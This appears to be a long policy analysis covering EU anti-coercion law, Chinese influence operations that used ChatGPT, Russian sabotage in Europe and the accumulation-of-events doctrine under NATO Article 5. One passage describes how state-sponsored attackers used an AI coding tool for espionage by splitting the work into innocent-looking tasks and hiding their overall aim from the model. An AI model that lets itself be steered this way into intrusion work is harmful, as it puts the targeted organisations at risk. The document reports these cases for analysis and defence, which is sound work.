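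Another obstacle is that a finding of coercion needs a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, counts 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. Twelve member states do not appear in the data, and the broadest episode involved seven. Even if all seven had voted for a finding, at least eight others would have had to join them and risk retaliation over a dispute that didn't involve them.

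The count helps explain why a vote would be difficult, but it doesn't show that governments would have voted no. A country that nobody has targeted may still support a neighbour, if only because it might need help later.

GTPO proposes that the Commission should have to open an examination when published indicators are met, and that the Commission rather than the Council should decide whether coercion exists. Governments would keep control over countermeasures. The reasoning is the same as for a low reporting threshold and a high response threshold, since a finding imposes no direct penalty on the other country. However, the EU acknowledges in the regulation's preamble that a finding can significantly affect relations with that country, which might retaliate before the EU had agreed on any response.

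The Commission is also preparing a trade tool that would not require a finding of coercion. 观察者网's *欧盟对华憋新招* (2026) reports a draft plan for extra tariffs on products for which China supplies more than 40% of the EU's imports. The Commission could act unless a qualified majority of governments objected, so governments that did not want to take a position could stay silent. Import shares are much easier to establish than a foreign government's motives. But a 40% share may only mean that Chinese goods are cheap, and a state can put severe pressure on one fishing region without supplying 40% of the EU's imports of any product.

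Agreeing that coercion had occurred would not settle how to respond. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) finds that the EU still lacks clear guidelines on applying countermeasures.

### Data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", whose activity concerned economic policy but involved no trade restrictions. Both groups probably originated in China. The operators used VPNs to access ChatGPT and prompted it in Chinese. OpenAI banned the accounts.

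The operators of Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. Posing as Americans, they used ChatGPT to write short comments claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. They also asked it for comic strips, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, about the prices at a power grid operator's auction. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted this material next to links to genuine news stories.

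Besides its work on electricity, the group tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, although ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying. The operators also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. One of their internal reports covered how to build believable Facebook accounts, keep backups and hide from the platform that the accounts were coordinated.

The Tech and Tariffs operators wrote comments and had ChatGPT draw cartoons attacking American tariffs and accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance. They told it to draw Trump but leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. They asked for material in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Their vocabulary suggested a connection with China's police and security system, but OpenAI could not identify their organisation.

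OpenAI also linked Tech and Tariffs to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. Accounts in both groups reposted or quoted the same material, sometimes within hours. The accounts apparently did not use OpenAI's models to write the posts about stolen data, so an AI company had again found part of a campaign in which its own product had no visible role.

OpenAI gave no total for the accounts or posts. It placed the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it saw no spread beyond one platform, and most of the posts it found got little or no engagement. Category 2 might be more accurate for the data-centre group, because OpenAI elsewhere describes the group's material as appearing on several platforms, but hardly anybody engaged with it.

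The operators joined arguments that Americans were already having. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40% supported them. In another poll, seven in ten said that Trump's tariffs had raised the prices they paid. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of data-centre projects, representing more than $150 billion of potential investment, according to Data Center Watch figures quoted by The Next Web (2026). The operators' posts can't explain opposition on that scale, because almost nobody read them.

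OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the finding echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. In its own account, OpenAI is more careful than that headline, acknowledging that the public's concerns already existed and that it found no evidence of a meaningful effect. Still, a reader who remembered only the headline might unfairly suspect a neighbour who was worried about an electricity bill.

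### The two groups under the EU definition

The EU's law protects only the choices of the EU and its member states. The data-centre posts mainly targeted Americans. The Tech and Tariffs group addressed audiences in several parts of the world, and some of its material was in Italian, but OpenAI described no attempt to change a decision by Italy or the EU. Suppose instead that both groups had aimed their posts at an EU country's policies.

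| What the definition requires | Result |
|---|---|
| Conduct attributable to a foreign state | Uncertain: a contractor's work counts if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, which OpenAI did not establish for either group |
| A measure affecting trade or investment, or the threat of one | Fails: the operators restricted nothing and threatened nothing |
| The aim of obtaining a particular act | Doubtful: the posts criticised policies but made no specific demand |
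| Interference in a sovereign choice | Doubtful: the operators tried to deceive the public, not to make a choice costly for the government |

A lawyer might challenge the second result. The regulation defines a "third-country measure" as any action attributable to a foreign state, a definition wide enough to include a propaganda campaign. If the posts led a town to reject a data centre, they would also have affected investment.

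The order of events is a problem for this argument. In economic coercion, a state causes or threatens economic harm to obtain a political decision. With the data centre, the operators would have influenced a political decision in order to cause economic harm, the loss of the investment. Nobody would have used that loss to put pressure on the town.

Economic coercion and covert campaigns also differ in how much secrecy they allow. A government has to know about a demand before it can give in to it, whereas the fake Americans were useful only as long as nobody knew who ran them. Some economic coercion is deniable, such as a customs delay that officials blame on a computer fault, but it still works only if the target can guess what would end the delay.

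### Posts that accompany a real restriction

If the foreign state in the port campaign had also threatened to stop buying fish until parliament renewed the lease, that threat alone could meet the EU definition. The fake experts' articles and the forged memo would still not be trade measures, but they could be evidence about the threatened one. The factor concerning a pattern of interference is not limited to trade, and the preamble mentions "hybrid means" of coercion.

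Such evidence would be most useful if the state never made its threat openly. Suppose it stopped the fish imports, citing a health problem, and the false accounts began telling voters that the boats would sail again once the lease was signed. If investigators could show that the state ran the accounts, the posts would reveal the real purpose of the ban. An AI developer that discovered the accounts could send its findings to the Commission's contact point, although the regulation would not require it to.

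Coinciding dates would not be enough to connect a covert campaign with economic pressure. OpenAI noted that the false claims about stolen ChatGPT data appeared when Trump had announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and shortly after the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a higher industrial priority. But a trade dispute produces a lot of commentary, some of it from propagandists who are just following the news. The tariff was also an American measure, so to connect the posts with Chinese economic pressure, investigators would need evidence of a Chinese restriction or threat with the same aim.

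Adding the posts to the case might not permit a stronger response either. The EU's countermeasures may not exceed the injury caused by economic coercion. The fishing industry could document its lost sales, but nobody could easily put a monetary value on the damage the forged memo did to a minister's reputation, or show that the import ban had caused it.

### Little evidence of AI in the pressure itself

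There is little public evidence that governments use AI to plan or apply economic pressure. The closest examples are the two June 2026 cases, in which AI produced propaganda about economic policy. Neither case shows that a government used AI to choose which imports to block, time a tariff or identify the companies most likely to lobby for concessions.

Propaganda against a rival's industry also has precedents. OpenAI compares its cases with a Chinese network that used fake accounts in 2022 to attack Lynas Rare Earths over a planned processing plant in Texas. The network then targeted a Canadian and an American company after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant judged that the network wanted to damage companies challenging China's dominance in rare earths. The operators in OpenAI's cases later used fake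 accounts against OpenAI in much the same way.

Governments may be using AI for this work despite the lack of evidence. OpenAI reports that Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models run on local computers, where no developer would see the requests. A trade ministry could do the same. Even on a commercial service, the requests might reveal little. An official planning a boycott could ask which products a country buys mainly from one supplier, but an official in that country could ask the same question to reduce its dependence.

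## Sabotage in Europe: finding a campaign among separate crimes

Unlike most propaganda and trade pressure, sabotage is almost always a crime. When somebody sets fire to a warehouse, the owner calls the fire service and the police, so the event itself is nearly always reported. But a fire in Lithuania, a broken cable in the Gulf of Finland and a damaged railway line in Poland go to different investigators, who may have no reason to compare them. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) describes such incidents as "individually small" parts of a coordinated campaign to make supporting Ukraine more expensive.

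### What the count of 151 includes

One widely cited count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. Poland had 31, France 20, Germany and Lithuania 15 each, the United Kingdom 12 and Estonia 11. The count includes failed plots. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, the first edition covered 110 incidents up to July 2025, of which attackers carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21.

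The 151 incidents are ones that authorities or media have directly attributed to the Kremlin, according to ICCT's *Julian Lanchès and Kacper Rekawek on Russia's hybrid attacks in Europe* (2026). That standard doesn't require a conviction, and read literally, a press report could be enough to meet it. Diaz's *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, a 2026 playbook for the Council on Foreign Relations, therefore overstates what the incidents are when it calls them "confirmed" industrial sabotage. Many were not industrial, including a plot to murder a Russian dissident in France and a case in which a group of Serbians left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris.

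Other researchers have used stricter or looser standards. *White Paper on Russian Acts of Sabotage and Subversion* (Bryjka, Dyner and Kozioł, 2026) compares several counts, including one by the Washington think tank CSIS. ACLED (2025), an organisation that collects data on political violence, counted activity that was only suspected to be Russian.

| Count | Period | Incidents | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
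| CSIS | January 2022 to March 2025 | 52 | At least three credible sources for Russian involvement, plus expert review |
| Leiden University | 2022 to 2024 | 63 | Hybrid operations, including vandalism and influence operations |
| US Helsinki Commission | February 2022 to September 2024 | 150 | Hybrid operations; 35% were information manipulation or election interference |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Attribution to the Kremlin by authorities or media |
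| ACLED | January 2022 to April 2025 | 190 | Suspected Russian activity, including 59 drone overflights |

The number of sabotage incidents recorded depends heavily on the standard for counting them. ICCT counts 15 incidents in Germany over four years, while German security authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone. The authorities rarely identify the perpetrators, so most of these attempts may never enter a count that requires attribution.

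Attribution also takes time. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in February 2026, 29 had happened during the period its first edition covered, 20 of them in 2024. Many became public only when an investigation ended or new evidence appeared, so recent trends are unreliable. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported a steep fall in Russian sabotage in the first half of 2025, when an analyst had found only four incidents or attempts. ICCT later added eight cases from early 2025, so part of the fall was probably due to cases coming to light late.

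Sabotage rose by 16% in the year to September 2026, according to the latest figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, reported in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks doubled from seven to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11. But arson's share of all recorded incidents went from 7% to 16%, which implies that the total number of recorded incidents fell from roughly 100 to roughly 90. An official who watched only that total would have seen a modest improvement while the attacks became more dangerous.

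### A fire, a railway line and a cable

In September 2024, two pairs of people tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that makes military supplies for Ukraine. The first pair were a Spanish citizen and a dual Spanish-Colombian citizen. The second pair, a Russian and a Belarusian, had travelled from Spain and failed to light the fire. To the company, this was a local crime by foreigners with no obvious connection to Russian intelligence.

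Investigators then found a Colombian intermediary in Spain and a Cuban who had come to inspect the damage. ICCT attributes the attempts to the GRU and links the group to other Colombians. One took part in arson attacks in Poland and the Czech Republic, and another plotted attacks on infrastructure in Romania. Different people set the fires in different countries. Spain had no fires, but the best evidence of a connection was found there.

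In a more alarming case in November 2025, three Ukrainians blew up a section of railway track in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the gap. The explosives showed that the damage was deliberate, but not who ordered it. The evidence for that came from the attackers' movements and past. They had entered Poland for the attack and went straight back to Belarus, and one reportedly had long-standing ties to Russian intelligence and had taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine.

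The cable is the most doubtful case of the three. In December 2024, the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and damaged Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The Finnish coast guard seized the ship, which belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry oil despite sanctions. Crews sometimes drag anchors by accident, but many people saw the damage as another step in a campaign, because a ship's anchor had broken the Balticconnector gas pipeline in the same waters in October 2023 and several data cables in the Baltic had failed only weeks before Estlink 2.

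In October 2025, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges against the captain and two officers of the Eagle S. It held that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage occurred outside its territorial waters. The ruling left the claim of a deliberate Russian attack unresolved. A database that records only "Eagle S, sabotage" gives this case the same weight as the railway explosion.

### Who carries out the attacks

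The attackers' identities are a poor way to link the crimes, because Russia keeps recruiting new people. About 95% of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence, and around half had travelled to the target country for the job. Nearly all did it for money. Some did not know who the client was, so even a full confession may not identify a state.

Russia's own officers carried out 64% of recorded incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly reported by Cole (2026), in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*. Dragonfly says this shift happened because European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, which forced Russia to hire outsiders. The expulsions probably made the attackers less skilled, but they also made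 later attacks harder to attribute.

Shared handlers, payments and recruitment channels are better links between separate crimes. Recruiters often start people on small, low-paid tasks and offer more money for more serious ones. Polish authorities accused five people of photographing critical infrastructure, hanging posters and painting graffiti for Russian intelligence. Police would normally treat hanging a poster as trivial, but the person who paid for it may soon pay someone to set a fire.

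Police can find such links quickly when they compare cases across borders. In October 2026, arsonists attacked ground stations of the satellite internet service Starlink. The Insider reported the first arrests on 13 October, and by 30 October Lithuanian police had connected attacks in three EU countries to the same group.

### Recognition before attribution

Diaz wrote the playbook for American officials responding to physical attacks on allies. It separates two problems, which officials have to solve in order.

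Analysts must first recognise that there is a campaign. The attacks are spread over months or years and use different methods, so each can pass for an ordinary crime, an accident or a coincidence. Even when analysts notice a pattern, they have to determine whether a state is directing it or criminals are acting for their own reasons.

The second problem is to work out which state is responsible. Attackers hide behind criminals, civilian ships, unregistered drones and encrypted messages, so officials can often say only which state is probably responsible. Attribution comes after recognition, so the delays add up. Diaz warns that by the time officials have solved both problems, the attacker has often achieved much of what it wanted.

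The IISS findings suggest that this is too pessimistic about Russia's campaign as a whole. Sabotage has not led to a significant cut in military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025. However, the institute also found that European governments have not yet made sabotage less attractive to the Kremlin.

Investigators can also recognize a campaign and identify who is behind it at the same time. In the Lithuanian case, they traced the people behind the attackers and found both the wider network and its sponsor.

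### The first thirty days

The playbook's timetable begins when officials suspect an attack or campaign:

- **First 24 hours:** The White House's National Security Council staff set up a task force and choose a lead agency. The task force separates confirmed facts from gaps and agrees what officials will say in public before anyone has identified the attacker.
- **24 to 72 hours:** The task force searches the previous 12 to 24 months for incidents that share a type of target, a location or an adversary's characteristic methods. Other officials compare notes with allies and affected companies.
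- **72 hours to 30 days:** The task force assembles the evidence for attribution, with a level of confidence. Officials release supporting intelligence and weigh the possible responses.
- **After 30 days:** The lead agency carries out the chosen response, while diplomats coordinate with allies.

The search period is much longer than the six months in the EU's banking rule or the roughly 30 to 90 days in the criteria of Gomez and colleagues. The length matters because a 12-month search back from the Polish railway attack in November 2025 would have missed the Lithuanian arson attempts 14 months earlier, while a 24-month search would have included them.

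Analysts would need to repeat the search as police forces finished their investigations, though. In November 2025, they would have found some fires from 2024 without knowing that Russia was behind them. The task force also starts work only after somebody suspects an attack, so Diaz wants agencies to look for patterns continuously.

### Acting before certainty

To avoid waiting for proof, Diaz recommends that governments decide in advance how likely deliberate state action must be before they take each kind of step. Early responses should be reversible where possible, so that a government can act while still uncertain. The playbook offers four strategies, each with its own standard for attributing acts to a state.

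| Strategy | Typical steps | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collect intelligence, compare incidents, brief companies | Low to medium |
| Contain | Protect targets, disrupt networks of hired attackers, share intelligence with allies, make no public accusation | Medium |
| Deter and respond | Accuse the state publicly, impose sanctions, expel intelligence officers | High, but short of legal proof |
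| Transform | Impose comprehensive sanctions, dismantle the networks, restructure alliances | Very high |

The case for reversible steps is strongest for monitoring and containment. The government can send extra guards at a power station home if they turn out to be unnecessary, but a public accusation is much harder to take back.

Reversible steps can still harm people. The Insider reported in November 2026 that Estonia would close all its border crossings with Russia after a suspected GRU plot against a drone maker. Even if a government later reopens a border, people will have missed visits while it was closed.

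Diaz cites NATO's Baltic Sentry patrols, which began in January 2025, as evidence that visible action can deter attacks even without firm attribution. Cable incidents became less frequent, according to the playbook. But there were few to begin with, and some may have been accidents, so the decline is weak evidence of deterrence.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, six weeks after the railway explosion, hackers attacked Poland's energy system during a spell of snow and cold. They struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to deliberate arson. The operators lost remote contact with the wind and solar farms, but electricity production continued. Security software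 stopped a destructive program at the heat and power plant, and customers kept their heating.

Establishing the full extent of the campaign took much longer. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August 2026 after an investigation of more than three months, described an attack on a second heat and power plant that same December. The attackers had shut down a steam turbine at the plant, which heats the homes of roughly 50,000 people, according to The Hacker News (2026). Again, customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Anyone who judged the attack on each site by its effect on the public would have found almost nothing to report.

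The full version of CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* contains one of the few documented traces of AI in this kind of sabotage. A large language model had probably written much of the file-destroying script that the attackers used at the manufacturing company. The script was not especially good, and one part meant to save time made it slower. The code also had no distinctive features, so investigators could not use it to identify the author.

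The AI-written script removed one clue to the attackers' identity, but investigators could still attribute the attack from the network infrastructure the attackers used. It overlapped with that of Static Tundra, a group the FBI links to the FSB, Russia's security service. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm, a group associated with the GRU, had also taken part.

A register limited to AI incidents would misrepresent this campaign. It might include the manufacturing company, which CERT Polska considers an opportunistic target, but leave out the power stations. Among the sabotage databases, Bryjka and colleagues' excludes cyberattacks, and Diaz's excludes those without physical consequences. The railway explosion and most of the energy attack could therefore be in separate records, although they happened in the same country within six weeks and investigators linked both to Russia.

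ICCT's account of recruitment does not mention AI. It describes recruiters who find young people on Telegram and TikTok and sometimes present tasks as a game. Diaz discusses AI only as a tool for defenders, who could use it to search ship movements, drone reports, satellite images and recruitment posts for signs of a campaign.

### An AI operation that stood out alone

The clearest case of a state-sponsored group using AI to break into computer systems was espionage rather than sabotage. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool in mid-September 2025, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to enter the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small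 number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each intrusion.

This operation met Gomez and colleagues' criteria for escalation on severity alone, so it did not need a two-year search for related incidents. Within ten days of starting its investigation, the company had mapped the operation, banned accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

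The attackers exploited the weakness of judging acts one at a time by dividing the work into small tasks that seemed innocent and hiding the overall purpose from the model. Anthropic could connect the tasks because they had all passed through its service. No single company or police force has comparable records of fires, railway damage and broken cables across Europe.

### Accidents and ordinary crimes

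People who expect a campaign may see it in unrelated events. In January 2025, a data cable broke between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland, and Sweden seized a cargo ship, the Vezhen, on suspicion of sabotage. About a week later, the Swedish prosecutor concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the damage, and released the ship. The seizure was a reversible response that worked as intended, although it delayed the ship and its crew.

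The playbook makes a mistake of this kind when it lists the Nord Stream gas pipelines among the infrastructure that Russian shadow-fleet ships cut with their anchors. Saboteurs destroyed the pipelines with explosives in September 2022, and German prosecutors have since pursued Ukrainian suspects. A state may well have been involved, but the evidence does not show that the attack was part of a Russian anchor campaign.

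Chance alone can produce convincing patterns. Suppose a country's railways have an average of two unexplained cable cuts a month, all with separate causes. The chance that at least one month in two years will have six or more is still about one in three. If analysts watch ten unrelated types of incident that are equally common, the chance that at least one type will have such a month is about 98%. Analysts who search long enough for shared targets, places or methods will probably find coincidences that look like a plan, and an AI tool that scans more data would find more of them. A shared payment account or handler is much less likely to be a coincidence.

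False alarms can also help Russia. An Associated Press investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) found that even failed plots benefit Moscow by occupying European security services. An accident that looks like a plot can do the same, and a wrong accusation makes correct ones easier to dismiss. The Kremlin denies any connection with the campaign.

A register can include doubtful cases without treating them all as Russian attacks. For a map published in October 2026, journalists from 17 European public broadcasters compiled hundreds of incidents from the previous six months. They classified each incident by how firmly it had been attributed to Russia and by whom (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026, *Sabotage, drones and airspace violations*). With a similar system, an authority could have recorded the Vezhen as a suspected case in January 2025 and changed the entry a week later, when the prosecutor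 ruled out sabotage.

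## When small attacks add up to an armed attack

If investigators prove that one state was behind a dozen fires, the victim's government still has to decide how it may respond. One burnt warehouse does not entitle it to use military force, but some lawyers think a series of such attacks can, under the accumulation of events doctrine. NATO has begun to use similar language. Like DORA's rule for bank outages, the doctrine lets small events reach a threshold together, but the risk of misapplying it is war rather than an unnecessary report.

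### Scale and effects

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the American government justified its support for the contras as collective self-defence of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The International Court of Justice therefore had to decide whether Nicaragua had committed an armed attack on any of them.

The judges distinguished armed attacks, "the most grave forms of the use of force", from less grave forms. They held that a state can commit an armed attack by sending either soldiers or irregular fighters. For irregular fighters, the test is whether the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack, rather than "a mere frontier incident", if regular forces had carried it out. The judges did not say how many deaths or how much damage an armed attack requires.

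Some kinds of help to fighters do not qualify as an armed attack at any scale. The judges held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may be an unlawful use of force or a prohibited intervention. They applied this even to the period when the flow of weapons through Nicaragua to El Salvador's rebels was at its peak, and even assuming Nicaragua's government was involved.

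A state that suffers a use of force less grave than an armed attack may take proportionate countermeasures itself, but the judges held that another state may not use force on its behalf. A country that faces dozens of small attacks may therefore have no right to its allies' military help unless it can count the attacks together.

### The accumulation of events

The doctrine also has a German name, *Nadelstichtaktik*, or "pinprick tactics". Brigadier-General Paul Ducheine, a military lawyer at the NATO Defense College, quotes a handbook by Gill and Fleck in the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026). The handbook applies the doctrine to "a series of smaller related armed incidents" that share the purpose of destabilising the victim or forcing political concessions from it. This wording sets no minimum number of incidents and no time window.

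Governments can cite a pattern of attacks to justify the scale of their response, as well as to show that the threshold was reached. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States argued that Iran's earlier attacks made the latest one graver, made self-defence more necessary and "helped to shape the appropriate response". The last point could matter even if the latest attack was serious enough by itself to count as an armed attack, because a response that looks excessive after one missile may look proportionate after a missile and several mines.

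### What the judges have said

The International Court of Justice has briefly referred to accumulation in three cases. In *Nicaragua*, it considered cross-border raids into Honduras and Costa Rica in 1982, 1983 and 1984. The judges had so little information that they found it difficult to decide whether the raids amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. They rejected the American claim for other reasons, including that neither country had behaved at the time as though it was under armed attack or had asked the United States for help.

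*Oil Platforms* contains the fullest discussion. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and injured six crew members. Three days later, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. The United States described the missile as the latest in a series of Iranian attacks, and the International Court of Justice (2003) examined each of them.

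| Alleged Iranian attack in 1987 | What the judges found lacking |
|---|---|
| A mine struck the Bridgeton, an American-flagged ship, in July | Proof that anyone had laid the mine to harm that ship or other American ones |
| A mine struck the Texaco Caribbean in August | An American flag: the ship was American-owned, but that was not enough |
| Gunboats and a platform fired on American helicopters in October | Persuasive evidence that it happened |
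| The ship Iran Ajr laid mines in international waters | Evidence that the mines were meant specifically for the United States |
| A missile hit the Sea Isle City in October | Proof that Iran fired it, and a specific target: from more than 100 km away, nobody could have aimed it at that ship |

The judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for all the incidents. "Even taken cumulatively", they wrote, the incidents did not seem to constitute an armed attack on the United States. Before considering the total, they had checked how much each incident could add to it, and most could add very little.

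But the threshold is not necessarily high. Later in the same judgment, the judges did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence. The American case failed largely because of weak evidence and uncertainty about the targets, so the judgment gives little idea of how many well-documented small attacks would be enough.

In *Congo v. Uganda*, there was better evidence of a series of attacks, but not enough to attribute them to a state. Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and claimed self-defence against rebels attacking from Congolese territory. Judge Kateka, whom Uganda had appointed, pointed out in his dissent (*Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*) that the majority had accepted the evidence of a series of attacks. But the International Court of Justice (2005) found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was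 involved, so it held that the attacks could not be attributed to Congo even if they "could be regarded as cumulative in character".

These passages do not rule in favour of the doctrine. The judges did not accept a claim of self-defence based on accumulated attacks in any of the three cases, but they did not reject the idea either. If the law ruled out adding attacks together, they could have said so in *Oil Platforms* instead of examining the series. According to a footnote in the journal *JUSTICE*, the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein reads several of the court's judgments as allowing an accumulation of acts to count as an armed attack. That reading is reasonable, but a government that used it would be relying on an assumption the judges made for the sake of argument.

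### How NATO's position developed

Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. It refers to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, so NATO cannot make an event an armed attack in international law simply by calling it one. Each member decides what help to give, which may include force.

| Statement | What could lead to Article 5 | Whether small acts may be added together |
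|---|---|---|
| Warsaw summit, 2016 | Hybrid warfare | Not mentioned |
| Brussels summit, 2021 | Significant malicious cyber activities, in certain circumstances | Yes, for cyber activities |
| Strategic Concept, 2022 | Cyber activities, and hybrid operations | Yes for cyber activities; not mentioned for hybrid operations |
| Senior official, 30 November 2026 | Hybrid and cyber attacks | Not mentioned |

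NATO has explicitly said that cyber activities can add up to an armed attack, but it has not said so for other kinds of activity. Nor has it clearly said that a fire, a cut cable and a hacked power station may count together. The word "hybrid" suggests a mixture of methods, so the allies could interpret their existing statements to allow this, but they could also decline to.

Two incidents in 2026 gave reason to discuss whether small attacks can add up to an armed attack. On 14 August, somebody tried to attack a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called it a Russian hybrid attack and said the evidence was clear, according to Anadolu's article *NATO expresses solidarity with Germany after alleged Russian ‘hybrid attack’ in Leipzig*. In September, a Russian drone struck a train near the Polish-Ukrainian border.

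Pressorg24's *В НАТО заговорили о статье 5 из-за российских гибридных атак*, relaying a Politico report, reports that some allies then informally proposed defining a line beyond which a series of hybrid attacks could raise the question of Article 5, but there was no consensus. A senior diplomat described the current strategy as staying calm and continuing to support Ukraine. Later that September, Rutte declined to say whether an attack of an unclear nature would trigger Article 5 (BlackSeaNews' *Рютте відмовився відповісти, чи буде активовано статтю 5 у разі гібридної атаки*).

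An unnamed senior official gave the 30 November warning to journalists in Brussels, according to 24 Канал's *Можуть задіяти статтю 5* (2026). BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО* reports the official as saying that Russia was carrying out more hybrid attacks and had become readier to risk lives in NATO countries, citing the Leipzig drone, which had carried military-type munitions. The official said hybrid attacks could reach the level at which allies invoke Article 5, but the allies would decide what to do at the time. They would not have to respond in kind, and could answer a major cyberattack by imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats or changing where their forces are stationed.

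This mostly restated existing policy, despite the headlines. The official did not say how many attacks, or how much damage, would add up to an armed attack. The list of possible responses was more informative, because most of them do not require an armed attack. A NATO member may expel diplomats over a single act of sabotage, or without giving a reason.

### Three attacks in 2031

Ducheine uses a fictional scenario to explore what explicitly deciding to add hybrid attacks together would involve. In the scenario, three attacks hit Europe on 7 December 2031.

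| Attack | Harm | Evidence about who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in an iPhone update | Apple's payment services, which 37% of Europeans use, stop working; riots and looting follow | The update came from internet addresses in Belarus |
| Ransomware on a European railway network | Passengers are stranded, and several people die when two trains collide | A Chechen hacking group with strong ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service designed the malware |
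| Sabotage of a Swedish substation | Power and heating fail in Stockholm, and power also fails in part of Denmark | Police arrest three people with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic papers |

The first clues about the attackers emerge by the evening of 8 December. On 12 December, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, decides to treat the three events together as one armed attack, so that members may use force in self-defence. To do this, the Council has to combine the effects of the attacks, the countries that suffered them and the groups that carried them out.

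Adding up the effects has the most legal support. Ducheine says that case law and legal doctrine "already accept" that a series of small armed incidents can amount to an armed attack. This somewhat overstates the case law, because the judges decided so little. Applying the doctrine to the scenario is also partly new, because the established wording concerns armed incidents, while two of the three attacks use malware. Ducheine acknowledges that the Council's decision would be the first to establish that small hybrid and cyber attacks can together trigger self-defence.

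Ducheine adds together the harm to different countries, starting from collective self-defence, under which allies already treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty normally applies after at least one country has suffered an armed attack, and in the scenario perhaps none has. Sweden has lost power, other countries have lost trains or payment services, and the harm reaches the threshold only when it is counted across the whole alliance.

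The judgments offer little support for combining smaller injuries to different countries. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States could not rely on attacks on other countries' ships, because it had not claimed to be defending those countries at their request. In *Nicaragua*, the judges required the victim to declare that it had suffered an armed attack and to ask for help. It is unclear whether Sweden could make that declaration if its own losses did not amount to an armed attack. NATO members could make their declarations and requests together, but they would be the first to claim that smaller injuries to several countries add up to one armed attack.

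Combining attacks by different attackers is the most doubtful step. Ducheine would allow it if the attackers were "sufficiently related". Evidence of this could be a common goal or a coordinated campaign under some form of unified command. The post compares such attackers with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance of the Cold War. If forces from two of its members had crossed the border into West Germany on the alliance's behalf, NATO would probably have held all of them responsible.

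The Warsaw Pact, however, was a public alliance with a joint command. A hacking group with "strong ties" to an intelligence service may be following its orders, selling it software or merely enjoying its protection. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the judges found that Uganda had trained and armed a Congolese rebel movement, but they found no proof that Uganda controlled how the movement used this help, so they did not treat the movement's conduct as Uganda's. A common goal is even weaker evidence, because Russia, Belarus and a criminal gang could all want to disrupt Europe without working together.

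The scenario is also easier than most real campaigns. The harm is severe enough that a lawyer could argue that a deadly train collision or a winter blackout in a capital city already has the effects of an armed attack. The evidence also arrives within days, whereas German and Polish authorities have needed months in real cases. Ducheine accepts that gathering reliable evidence often takes significant time, and that the links between attackers may be hard to establish.

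### Can disinformation count?

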